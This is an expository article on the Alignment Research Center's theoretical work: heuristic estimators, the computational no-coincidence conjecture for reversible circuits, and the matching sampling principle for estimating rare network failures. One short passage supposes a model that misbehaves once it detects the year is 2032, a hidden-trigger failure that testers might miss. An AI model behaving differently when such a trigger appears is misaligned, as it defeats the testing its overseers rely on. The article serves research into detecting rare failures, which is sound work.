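Christiano and colleagues also built an estimator for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of addition and multiplication gates. Take a circuit with one input z, drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and two gates:

y = z × z, and w = y × y.

The task is to estimate the average of w, which is really 3.

Mean propagation applies the presumption of independence at every gate. The mean of z is 0, so the method gives an estimate of 0 × 0 = 0 for y and also 0 for w. It does not account for the fact that both inputs of the first gate are the same number.

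Covariance propagation also tracks the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the mean of y is 0 + 1 = 1. The method computes further variances and covariances as if the values were jointly normal, which gives y a variance of 2. The mean of w is then 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, which is exact.

This method gives the wrong average if we add one more gate, v = w × y. The estimate for v requires the covariance of w and y. Treating y as normal gives a covariance of 4, so the estimate is 3 × 1 + 4 = 7, but the true average is 15. The error arises because y is the square of a normal variable, so its distribution is skewed, while a normal distribution is symmetric. Cumulants measure features like skew. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance or covariance, and higher ones measure relationships among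 three or more values that the lower ones don't account for. The third cumulant of y is 8. Cumulant propagation can track the few higher-order terms needed to calculate it, which raises the covariance of w and y to 12 and the estimate for v to 15.

A large circuit has too many cumulants to track them all. In this system, a heuristic argument π is a list of the cumulants to track, and the estimator sets the rest to zero. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants usually helped, but they published no experiments in 2022. ARC's measurements on neural networks came in 2026.

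Setting the rest to zero causes the method's main failure. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and π tracks covariances of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not the one between X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Setting the missing covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square, which can't be negative. X and Z can't be uncorrelated when both are so strongly correlated with Y. Their covariance must be at least 0.62, and the natural guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

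This repair is easy for a handful of covariances, but it does not extend to higher cumulants. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the missing term is a sixth cumulant and the estimate for a square falls below −8,000. The repair picks the most random distribution that fits the known values, and in this example no such distribution exists. They believe the same weakness also produces probability estimates outside the range from 0 to 1.

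Cumulant propagation meets all the requirements except respect for proofs. Christiano and colleagues reject the obvious patch of replacing every negative estimate of a square with zero, because a simple version breaks linearity and because the patch amounts to assuming that the unseen terms exactly cancel the seen ones.

### Choosing arguments to mislead

Suppose X is the sum of 100 terms, 50 of them +1 and 50 −1, and the estimator finds no pattern in the signs. Each argument calculates one term. Someone who presents only the arguments for the positive terms can raise the estimate to 50, even though every argument is correct and the true sum is 0.

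Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve this. Take 300 terms, 100 of them worth +2 and 200 worth −1, so that the sum is again 0. Two sides take turns revealing a term, one arguing for a high estimate and the other for a low one. After each side has revealed 100 terms, the estimate is 100, because each +2 term moves it twice as far as a −1 term. Christiano and colleagues extend this to an infinite sum that converges to a finite value while the debated estimate grows without limit. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but selective arguments can make its estimate swing from one end of that range to the other forever.

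The estimator can't correct for such selection because its input contains only the arguments, not how somebody chose them. Christiano and colleagues hope that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. They write that if it also affected ordinary ones, their goal would be impossible and the whole project would be in doubt. The problem matters for ARC's plans to have computers search for explanations of neural networks, because a search that favours certain results could bias the estimate even if nobody intends to mislead.

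### Two questions with a prize

In 2023 ARC derived two questions from the negative squares that a mathematician could attempt without knowing anything about heuristic arguments. Both concern positive semidefinite (PSD) matrices, the symmetric matrices B with vᵀBv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Every table of covariances is a PSD matrix, because vᵀBv is the variance of a weighted sum of the variables and can't be negative. If a layer of a linear network multiplies independent standard normal inputs by a matrix A, the covariances of its outputs form the matrix AAᵀ. Calculating only some entries of AAᵀ therefore means tracking only some covariances.

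ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either question:

1. Somebody reveals m entries of an n × n matrix, including the whole diagonal. Can an algorithm decide in time Õ(nm) whether the gaps can be filled to make a real PSD matrix?
2. Given a real n × n matrix A and m entries of AAᵀ, with m at least proportional to n, can an algorithm find a PSD matrix with the same m entries in time Õ(nm)?

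The notation Õ ignores logarithmic factors, including those that depend on the required precision ε, and a matrix counts as PSD if none of its eigenvalues is below −ε. The table for X, Y and Z above is a small case of the first question, and the answer there is yes because any value from 0.62 to 1 fills the gap. In the second question, AAᵀ itself is always a solution. The difficulty is finding a solution fast enough, because when m is close to n, no known method computes AAᵀ in the time allowed.

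ARC would also accept a proof that no such algorithm exists, under any hardness assumption already in the literature. The offer ran for three months. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody sent a complete solution, and ARC gave three partial prizes of $500, one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis, and one to Shalev Ben-David for relating the problem to a known matrix norm. ARC guessed that the running time would have to grow with some power of the precision, not just with its logarithm.

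ARC responded by weakening its requirement that the estimate of vᵀAAᵀv be non-negative for every v at once. The estimate now had to be non-negative for a particular v only after the estimator had received a proof for that v.

A theorem by Eric Neyman also led ARC to weaken a requirement, again by considering only proofs about one x at a time. The theorem concerns estimators that, when given a proof that f is never negative, must give a non-negative estimate of f(x) for each x. No fast estimator can do this and also meet ARC's other requirements unless P = PP, where PP is a complexity class that contains NP. Almost no complexity theorist expects P = PP.

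### Errors that nobody could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from what it has already taken into account. Its running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Given no arguments, the estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 in total. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the total to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Given proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is the exact answer.

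After the first proof, the best guess at what the estimate will be after the second should still be 90.5. If it were anything else, the estimator should already have moved. In general, for any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

This is called iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to assign zero correlation between its error, Y − G(Y | Π), and any estimate it could make from the arguments in Π. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the other estimate to G(Y | Π) would improve it.

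Both properties have exact definitions, but a programmer may be able to satisfy them trivially. The estimator could check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′). Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also has to be linear and respect proofs. Even if it doesn't, the properties give little help in finding an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

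So they tried replacing the outer G with a true average over a known distribution of expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y))X is zero. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator f(Y) = 3c₂ has an average error of zero, but its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict it.

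Linear regression removes predictable errors of this kind, but it requires the correlations between the predictors. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating the correlation between just two estimates of the average product of correlated normal variables can be as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. The proof rules out only efficient merging by regression, but they conjecture that no other efficient method of merging would be accurate either. In a second test, on a matrix quantity called the permanent, regression was feasible but sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed, which left the principle without a satisfactory formal version.

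### Scoring an explanation

The six requirements constrain how an estimator responds to arguments, but they don't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits outputs 1 on all of its roughly one million inputs. If we treat the outputs as fair coin flips, the probability of this is about 2^(-1,000,000), which is about a million bits of surprise. Checking every input proves that the output is always 1, but the proof has about a million steps, and each seems to work out by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the result. A better explanation is that the last gate computes "q or not q" for some wire q. This takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state and leaves no surprise about the outputs.

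In 2022 Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an explanation π of a fact φ by

log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where |π| is the length of π. They considered this formula too crude, since not every step of an explanation is equally surprising. ARC developed the idea in 2024 under the name surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains once we have it. This gives a search for explanations something to minimise. It also supplies a reason to reject a list of trusted examples as an explanation of a model's behaviour, because the list costs about as much surprise as it removes. But surprise accounting is an informal framework with many details missing, and it depends on an estimator G that nobody has.

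### What could settle the problem

A single counterexample refutes a formal conjecture, but a proof that a list of requirements can't be met rules out only that version of the list and leaves the problem open. When Neyman's theorem showed that a strong version of respect for proofs was unattainable, ARC weakened the requirement. It did the same after the matrix questions turned out to be hard, and the approach based on accuracy ended with a search for another version of the principle. These decisions were sensible, because the requirements were only ever guesses about what a good estimator would look like.

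A positive answer would have to be a construction that people accept. If somebody presented an estimator that passed ARC's private examples, others could still object that it treats some inputs as special cases or is a disguised form of sampling. Problems of this kind have been solved before. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and others proposed definitions of "algorithm". No theorem could establish that the definitions matched the informal idea, but mathematicians accepted them because very different proposals turned out to be equivalent and nobody found a procedure they failed to cover.

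One way to get a conjecture from this problem is to ask only whether good arguments exist. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if no set of arguments can drive its estimate for a true statement to zero in a way that further arguments cannot reverse. But an estimator that always defers to the longest argument is sound and useless, so the definition means little until someone has a reasonable estimator to apply it to. The idea behind soundness is close to Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC found a way to test a version of that idea with an ordinary verifier, which only has to accept or reject.

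## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians are often confident about statements that nobody has proved. One such statement is that π is normal, which means roughly that every digit appears equally often in its decimal expansion. Gowers answers with a principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." Nobody has seen any sign of a reason for π to favour some digit, so mathematicians expect that it doesn't.

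Suppose that 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. For random digits, the expected share would be 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, so the excess would be 33 standard deviations. The principle predicts that the excess has an explanation, but not that it will continue. Jacob Hilton of ARC uses this example to distinguish the principle from ordinary induction, which would predict that the pattern continues whether or not it has an explanation.

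The reason a mathematical statement is true does not have to be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1 (below 100 there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second). Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for this bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes something similar about neural networks: that there is always an explanation of why a trained network performs so much better than a random one. ARC found that some researchers shared this intuition and others did not, and the claim was hard to debate because it was informal. ARC therefore formulated a precise version in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

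### The statement

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate's input can be recovered from its output. A reversible circuit C with 3n wires therefore permutes the 2³ⁿ strings of 3n bits. The property P(C), which is unrelated to the complexity class P, holds when no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

ARC conjectures that there exists a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

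- For every C with the property P(C), there exists a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there exists no π for which V(C, π) = 1.

The verifier is fixed before the circuit is chosen, so a single program has to handle circuits of every size. The advice string π is chosen after the circuit and may depend on it in any way. The conjecture requires only that π exist, however long it would take to find. "Every C" includes circuits deliberately designed to be baffling. The second requirement rules out a verifier that accepts a bare assertion that C has no hits, since it would accept random circuits too. ARC suspects that the length of π could even be roughly proportional to the size of C.

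The statement is formal only once "random" is defined. ARC thinks the exact definition matters little if the circuits are deep enough, but it gives a specific one, in which the circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three wires, assigned at random, and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

Some other choices would trivialise the conjecture. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips its third bit only when the other two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore maps the all-zeros input to itself, which is a hit. If random circuits contained only Toffoli gates, a verifier could reject every such circuit and accept all others without using π.

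### How unlikely it is to have no hits

To estimate how often a random circuit has no hits, treat it as a random shuffle of the strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. For each of them, the output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If we presume that these events are independent, the probability that none of them occurs is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 3 the circuit has nine wires, and 2⁶ = 64 inputs end in three zeros. Each has a 7/8 chance of not being a hit, so the chance of no hits at all is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. The exact figure for a random shuffle is about 0.0001, because two inputs can't share an output. For n = 20 the estimate is e^(−1,048,576).

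The second figure is so small that we would not expect even one circuit to have the property by chance. With ARC's choice of layers and gates, there are at most about e^(160,000) circuits for n = 20, and multiplying that by the probability for each circuit gives an expected number with the property of practically zero.

Yet circuits without hits exist. The simplest consists of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire. It turns any input that ends in n zeros into an output that ends in n ones, so it can't have a hit. This explanation takes one sentence, and a verifier can check it by reading the gates. The conjecture is that every circuit without hits has some explanation that a single verifier can check, even if the explanation is much longer and no human could follow it.

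Neyman, who wrote up the conjecture for ARC, reports that ARC sampled small circuits that had no hits. In each one, the structure that explained the lack of hits was obvious. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledges, because small circuits have little room for complicated structure and the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

A natural objection is that many mathematical facts seem to have no reason. If a long, arbitrary computer program halts after exactly 100 steps, there may be no explanation beyond running it and seeing that it does. Hilton replies that such facts are not outrageous coincidences. There are 1,024 statements that take 10 bits to specify. If 1% of them hold by chance, about ten will hold, and there is no need to look for a reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to turn up by chance anywhere among the available cases, as with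 the circuits for n = 20. The real disagreement is over whether a few outrageous coincidences might still have no explanation shorter than checking every case, and counting cases doesn't resolve it.

### Wordings that failed

According to Hilton, ARC tried counting triangles in random graphs before it turned to circuits. Each graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. The number of triangles is about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, we would expect none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have more than n^1.75 triangles by a margin that grows with n.

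The no-coincidence principle is a theorem in this case. Given a short advice string, a verifier that runs in time proportional to the number of edges can recognise all these graphs while accepting almost no random ones. The proof uses the fact that the number of triangles is the trace of a product of three matrices, one for each pair of groups. If the trace is far too large even after correcting for the number of edges at each vertex, one of the matrices must stretch some vector much more than a random matrix would, and that vector can serve as the advice string.

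ARC found this too easy to be informative. Westover, who wrote up his own attempts to refute the principle, pointed out that a program needs no advice if it has slightly more time. It can flag any graph that has an unusually well-connected vertex and count the triangles directly in every other graph. This takes n² steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about n^1.5 for reading the list of edges. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended ARC's theorem to polygons and permanents, and ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough.

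ARC then turned to Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version had two flaws:

- A verifier can ignore π and test the circuit on a few inputs. If a random circuit behaved like a random function, it would output 1 on seven given inputs with probability 1/128. A program that accepts whenever all seven outputs are 1 would therefore satisfy both requirements.
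- Random circuits don't behave like random functions. In some of the most natural distributions, most deep circuits output the same bit whatever the input is. If a sizeable share of them always output 1, the coincidence isn't surprising. The conjecture would then be false for a dull reason, because the verifier would have to accept all of these circuits and so could not reject 99% of random ones.

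The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Testing a few inputs can no longer reliably distinguish such a circuit from one that behaves like a random function, which outputs all zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. But random circuits of this kind still tend to ignore their inputs, and one that always outputs the same nonzero string has the property for no interesting reason.

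Reversible gates fix this because they never map two inputs to the same output, however deep the circuit is. The final version otherwise keeps the same idea. It sets the last n input bits to zero, which leaves 2n bits free, and the property concerns only the last n output bits. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a clever sampling method might make this version trivial too, in which case it would revise the statement again.

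The assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles has some support. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart once the circuit is deep enough. Gay and colleagues (2025) also proved that the outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Near-independence of pairs is enough to make the property rare. The expected number of hits is 2ⁿ, and if any two outputs were exactly independent, the variance would be at most 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality would then bound the probability of no hits by 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is far larger than e^(−2ⁿ), but for n = 10 it is below 0.1%.

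### Why 99% and not 100%

The verifier may accept some circuits that have hits, provided that few random circuits are among them. ARC gives an example of why this freedom is needed. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and shuffles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether it has hits depends only on the 2ⁿ settings of the middle n wires. Each setting gives a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. The circuits without hits avoid them only by chance, but the verifier still has to accept them all. It can do so by accepting every circuit that leaves its first n wires alone, since random circuits almost never do that.

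Hilton says that 99% of random objects "look random", but not 100%. For example, nearly every long random string of bits has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros. A verifier for the 99% version only has to detect, with the help of π, that a circuit departs from randomness in a way that could prevent hits. It might begin by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with unusual proportions. A verifier for the 100% version would have to establish that there are no hits.

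Neyman calls the 99% figure a lazy choice that keeps the conjecture bold without going into details, and he suspects that the conjecture would remain true if 99% were replaced with all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. The 99% clause, read literally, fails for n = 1. A random circuit is then a single gate, and 576 of the 40,320 possible gates, or 1.4%, have no hits. The verifier must accept all of these, so it can't reject 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) removes the problem by applying the clause only to random circuits that have at least one hit. Hilton finds this wording slightly more natural and regards the two versions as equivalent as long as the share of circuits with no hits tends to zero.

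If the verifier had to reject every circuit with a hit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see this, take any Boolean circuit B with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit C with 3n wires, in three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, as follows:

- C leaves x and y unchanged.
- If B(x) = 1, C leaves z unchanged.
- If B(x) = 0, C flips every bit of z.

Running C twice restores the input, so C is reversible. An input that ends in n zeros has z = 00…0. If B(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which is a hit. If B(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C has no hits exactly when B never outputs 1, that is, when B is unsatisfiable.

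ARC's footnote on this construction mistakenly says "satisfiable" instead of "unsatisfiable". As written, the construction would show that P(C) is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whereas ARC's conclusion is about coNP. P(C) is also in coNP, because a single counterexample disproves it. A verifier that never erred would therefore provide short proofs for one of the hardest problems in coNP, and hence for every problem in coNP.

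ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes that NP and coNP differ. When a reader asked Hilton why anyone who believes this should find the weaker conjecture plausible, he pointed to the contrast between 99% and 100% above. That contrast explains why the argument against NP = coNP doesn't apply to the weaker conjecture, but the positive case for the conjecture still rests on Gowers's principle. This basis makes the conjecture unusual in complexity theory. According to Neyman, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

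### What a proof or a refutation would require

A refutation would settle one of the largest open questions in complexity theory. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that NP = coNP.
2. Since P(C) is in coNP, it is then also in NP. So there is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts a circuit, given a suitable short π, exactly when the circuit has no hits.
3. Fewer than 1% of large random circuits have no hits, so this verifier rejects more than 99% of them, whatever π is.
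4. The verifier therefore meets both requirements, and the conjecture is true.

So if the conjecture is false, NP differs from coNP. P then also differs from NP, because P = NP would make all three classes equal. De Bona, who is inclined to think the conjecture is false, concludes that disproving it should be rather hard. Any refutation feasible today would have to rely on an unproved assumption. The assumption that NP differs from coNP is not known to be enough on its own, since ARC expects both that and its conjecture to be true.

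Cryptographic obfuscation does not provide an easy counterexample to the conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore a way to obfuscate a reversible circuit by making many small random changes, none of which alters what it computes. Someone could apply such a method to the circuit of NOT gates until it was unrecognisable. The resulting circuit C would still have no hits, and perhaps no efficient algorithm could discover why. But the list of changes is a short π, because a verifier can start from the NOT gates, replay the changes and check that it arrives at C.

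The same trick works for any efficient program that turns random numbers into circuits without hits, because those random numbers can serve as the advice string. So no single family of circuits that somebody knows how to generate can refute the conjecture. A reader of ARC's post similarly argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, since the proof that its circuits have no hits would itself be an explanation. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive refutations, because someone might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without exhibiting one. A conditional refutation would probably have to assume a limit on what verifiers can do even with the best possible advice, whereas most cryptographic assumptions concern algorithms without such advice.

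The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so those axioms can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to rule out that some huge circuit avoids all hits by luck. This is extremely improbable, but ARC expects that nobody can rule it out by deduction. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that very likely works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. ARC would find such a verifier more useful than a proof that one exists, because it would come with a formal language for at least one kind of heuristic argument.

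### Attempts to refute it

Westover expected the principle to hold in many settings for "dumb reasons" but not in general. He first generalised it to any efficient source of random circuits or logical formulas for which some property is rare. One property he considered was unsatisfiability. Random formulas with many clauses per variable are usually unsatisfiable, but the known kinds of proof of this are usually exponentially long. This suggested to him that unsatisfiability often has no short explanation, though he noted that some other kind of proof might be shorter.

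He later marked these generalisations as ones that "don't count", after learning from ARC's Jacob that his assumptions did not fit the principle. A property that is merely rare can occur by chance. In a random formula with n variables and a few brackets for each, all eight possible brackets on the same three variables, which cannot all be satisfied, appear together with a probability of order n⁻¹³. There are vastly more than n¹³ formulas, so many will be unsatisfiable by chance. By contrast, the estimated probability that a circuit has no hits is small even compared with one over the number of circuits.

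This left him with the opposite puzzle of why the conjecture isn't trivially true, if the estimate is so small that no circuit should have the property and there is nothing to explain. The estimate, e^(−2ⁿ), is a heuristic that treats circuits as random shuffles, and the circuit of NOT gates shows that it is lower than the real frequency. The conjecture concerns exactly those circuits for which the estimate is wrong. Westover's notes end without a refutation.

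### Raising the 99%

De Bona investigated how much the conjecture would imply. He showed that, under an extra assumption, the 99% in the conjecture can be replaced by any percentage below 100 for random circuits that have at least one hit. His method runs a second check on circuits the verifier got wrong.

A circuit is a false positive if it has a hit but the verifier V accepts it with some π. The hit and the π together are a short proof that the circuit is a false positive, so deciding whether a circuit is a false positive is in NP. Deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete, so some efficient translation f turns every false positive into a circuit with a hit and every other circuit into one without hits. The new verifier accepts C only if it receives one advice string with which V accepts C and another with which V accepts f(C).

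A circuit without hits passes both checks, because its translation has no hits either. A false positive passes the first check by definition. Its translation has a hit, so it passes the second only if V makes a mistake on the translation too. If at least a fraction δ of the false positives fail the second check, the error rate drops from 1% to at most 1% × (1 − δ). Repeating the step m times lowers it to at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds would bring it below one in a million. However, de Bona's bounds on the running time and the length of π may grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the desired error rate.

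The extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity, is that a suitable δ always exists. It could easily fail, because translations between problems tend to leave visible structure in their output. The construction from B above, for instance, never touches two thirds of the wires. A verifier that readily accepts structured circuits might accept nearly every translated circuit, and the second check would then catch almost nothing. De Bona concedes that something like this is conceivable, but he thinks that translating by way of another problem would probably remove the structure. Hilton replied that he saw no reason for the assumption to be true. He also said that the amplified version seems plausible to him anyway, so deriving it without the assumption would not much lower his confidence in the original.

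The exchange established a limit on amplification, assuming NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier whose error rate ε is below one over their number makes no errors. At that threshold, log(1/ε) is polynomial in the size of the circuit. Neyman observed that if the verifier's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), a verifier that never errs would run in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. He doubts that anyone will easily show such an equivalence.

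### From circuits to neural networks

ARC is interested in neural networks and uses reversible circuits as a stand-in for them. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson recalls that Paul Christiano chose reversible circuits because random neural networks were difficult to work with. Many such networks have the same flaw as random Boolean circuits, in that their outputs barely depend on their inputs.

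Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens. Their answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose two different inputs produce sums with correlation k at one layer. At the next layer of a very wide random network, the correlation is

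c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z, z₁ and z₂ are standard normal and z₁ and z₂ have correlation k. If the inputs are uncorrelated, z₁ and z₂ are independent, and the formula gives c(0) = (E[σ(z)])² / E[σ(z)²]. This is zero exactly when σ has an average of zero over the standard normal distribution. If the average isn't zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated.

The common function ReLU returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so its average is positive. Two uncorrelated inputs have correlation 0.32 after one such step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, climbing toward 1. Subtracting the average, 1/√(2π), from ReLU instead makes correlations shrink toward 0, with 0.5 falling to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 in three steps. (Aaronson's talk gives the average as 1/√π, but the paper has the correct figure.) The S-shaped function tanh, which already has an average of zero, also shrinks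 correlations toward 0.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays exponentially with depth if and only if σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero. They set the biases to zero, scale the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink, and exclude inputs that are multiples of each other. They also use a wide-network approximation that ignores terms of order 1/n², where n is the width. The width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth for the outputs to be as close to independent as the correlations suggest. At polynomial size, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small for reversible circuits, while the theorem shows only polynomially small dependence for networks.

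They then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. This version seems to be false as printed. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that do is exactly 1. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and no verifier could accept all of those networks and reject 99% of random ones. Aaronson's talk uses 2n input bits and n outputs instead, which brings the estimated probability of the coincidence back to e^(−2ⁿ).

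Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. In his talk, Aaronson was sceptical of Christiano's conjecture. He suspected that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason might be inscrutable by default. He also noted that one could make an even stronger conjecture, that an efficient algorithm can recognise the property without any advice. He and Dunbar had not managed to settle the question, and no proof or refutation of ARC's conjecture seems to have appeared since.

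The Alignment Research Center says it would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and move to a different line of research. It makes an exception for a refutation that exploits some accident of the wording. It considers the conjecture more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for one. For example, the conjecture might be true because the verifier accepts advice strings that don't describe a circuit's structure in any recognisable way.

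Even a sound refutation would not rule out ARC's hope. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. But the conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit without hits, so a few exceptional circuits at each size could be enough to refute it, and training might never produce a network that resembles them.

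## The matching sampling principle: a conjecture with one undefined word

The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture only accepts or rejects, so even a working verifier would not show how often a network fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs an estimator for that, and in 2025 it chose random sampling as its first standard for the estimator's accuracy. Under what ARC calls the matching sampling principle, an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as the average result from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

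Earlier experiments also played a part. Hilton recalls that his team tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular rare word. The probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they were limited to about 100,000 runs. A method that used the model's internal activity did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare word more common and then corrects for the change. ARC still expected that looking inside the model would eventually work better, so it went back to networks simple enough to prove theorems about.

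### How structure saves samples

Suppose testers worry that a model will misbehave once it detects that the year is 2032. They can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name. The resulting distribution may include a newspaper that would convince the model. Hilton imagines finding three neurons that each check one detail, and seeing from the weights that the model misbehaves when all three fire. An estimator could use this information even if nobody has an input that makes all three fire.

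The Alignment Research Center gives a numerical example of a similar case. A detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, they all hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one such case. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million inputs, or three million in total, but these estimates are rough because each condition would hold only about once. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 100 million inputs per condition, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

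The saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If one rare kind of input, with probability 10⁻⁹, satisfied all three, the true probability would be at least a billion times higher than the product. Three million samples would almost certainly not include such an input. The explanation π is supposed to supply that kind of knowledge.

### The first wording

Let M be a network architecture, and let M_θ be the network with parameters θ. M_θ takes n random bits x and returns a number. It can include the AI model, the detector C, and a generator that turns the random bits into realistic inputs. Its average output is then the failure probability p.

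ARC's first attempt at the principle was that for every architecture M there exists an estimator G, such that for all parameters θ there exists an explanation π no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

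The limits on time and error come from sampling. The average of 1/ε² random runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of one run. For ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 runs, and the typical error is 0.005 if the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often. ARC limits the length of π because it eventually wants to learn π alongside θ, and because it thinks an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

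This version can be satisfied trivially, because π can contain the answer. If the network's outputs are 0 or 1, their average is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so n + 1 bits are enough to write it down exactly. G can then copy the average from π, whatever ε is. One could object that copying isn't "mechanistic", but then only that undefined word would rule out this trivial solution.

### Adding a random context

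ARC's repair starts from the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to answer many questions about it. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the random bits x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a random c. The version that ARC stands behind is that for every M there exists a G, such that for all θ there exists a π no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every ε > 0:

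- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G is mechanistic.

Since π comes before c, nobody can tailor it to the question. A context of 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ questions, and an explanation the size of a trillion-parameter network has room for almost none of the answers. (If the context has only a few bits, π can still list them all, but G must also cope with long contexts.)

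The error limit applies on average over contexts c because no estimator could be expected to meet it for every c. The context might encode an arbitrary program that the network runs on x. To meet the limit for every c, G would have to analyse the worst possible program without any advice about it, because π can't depend on c.

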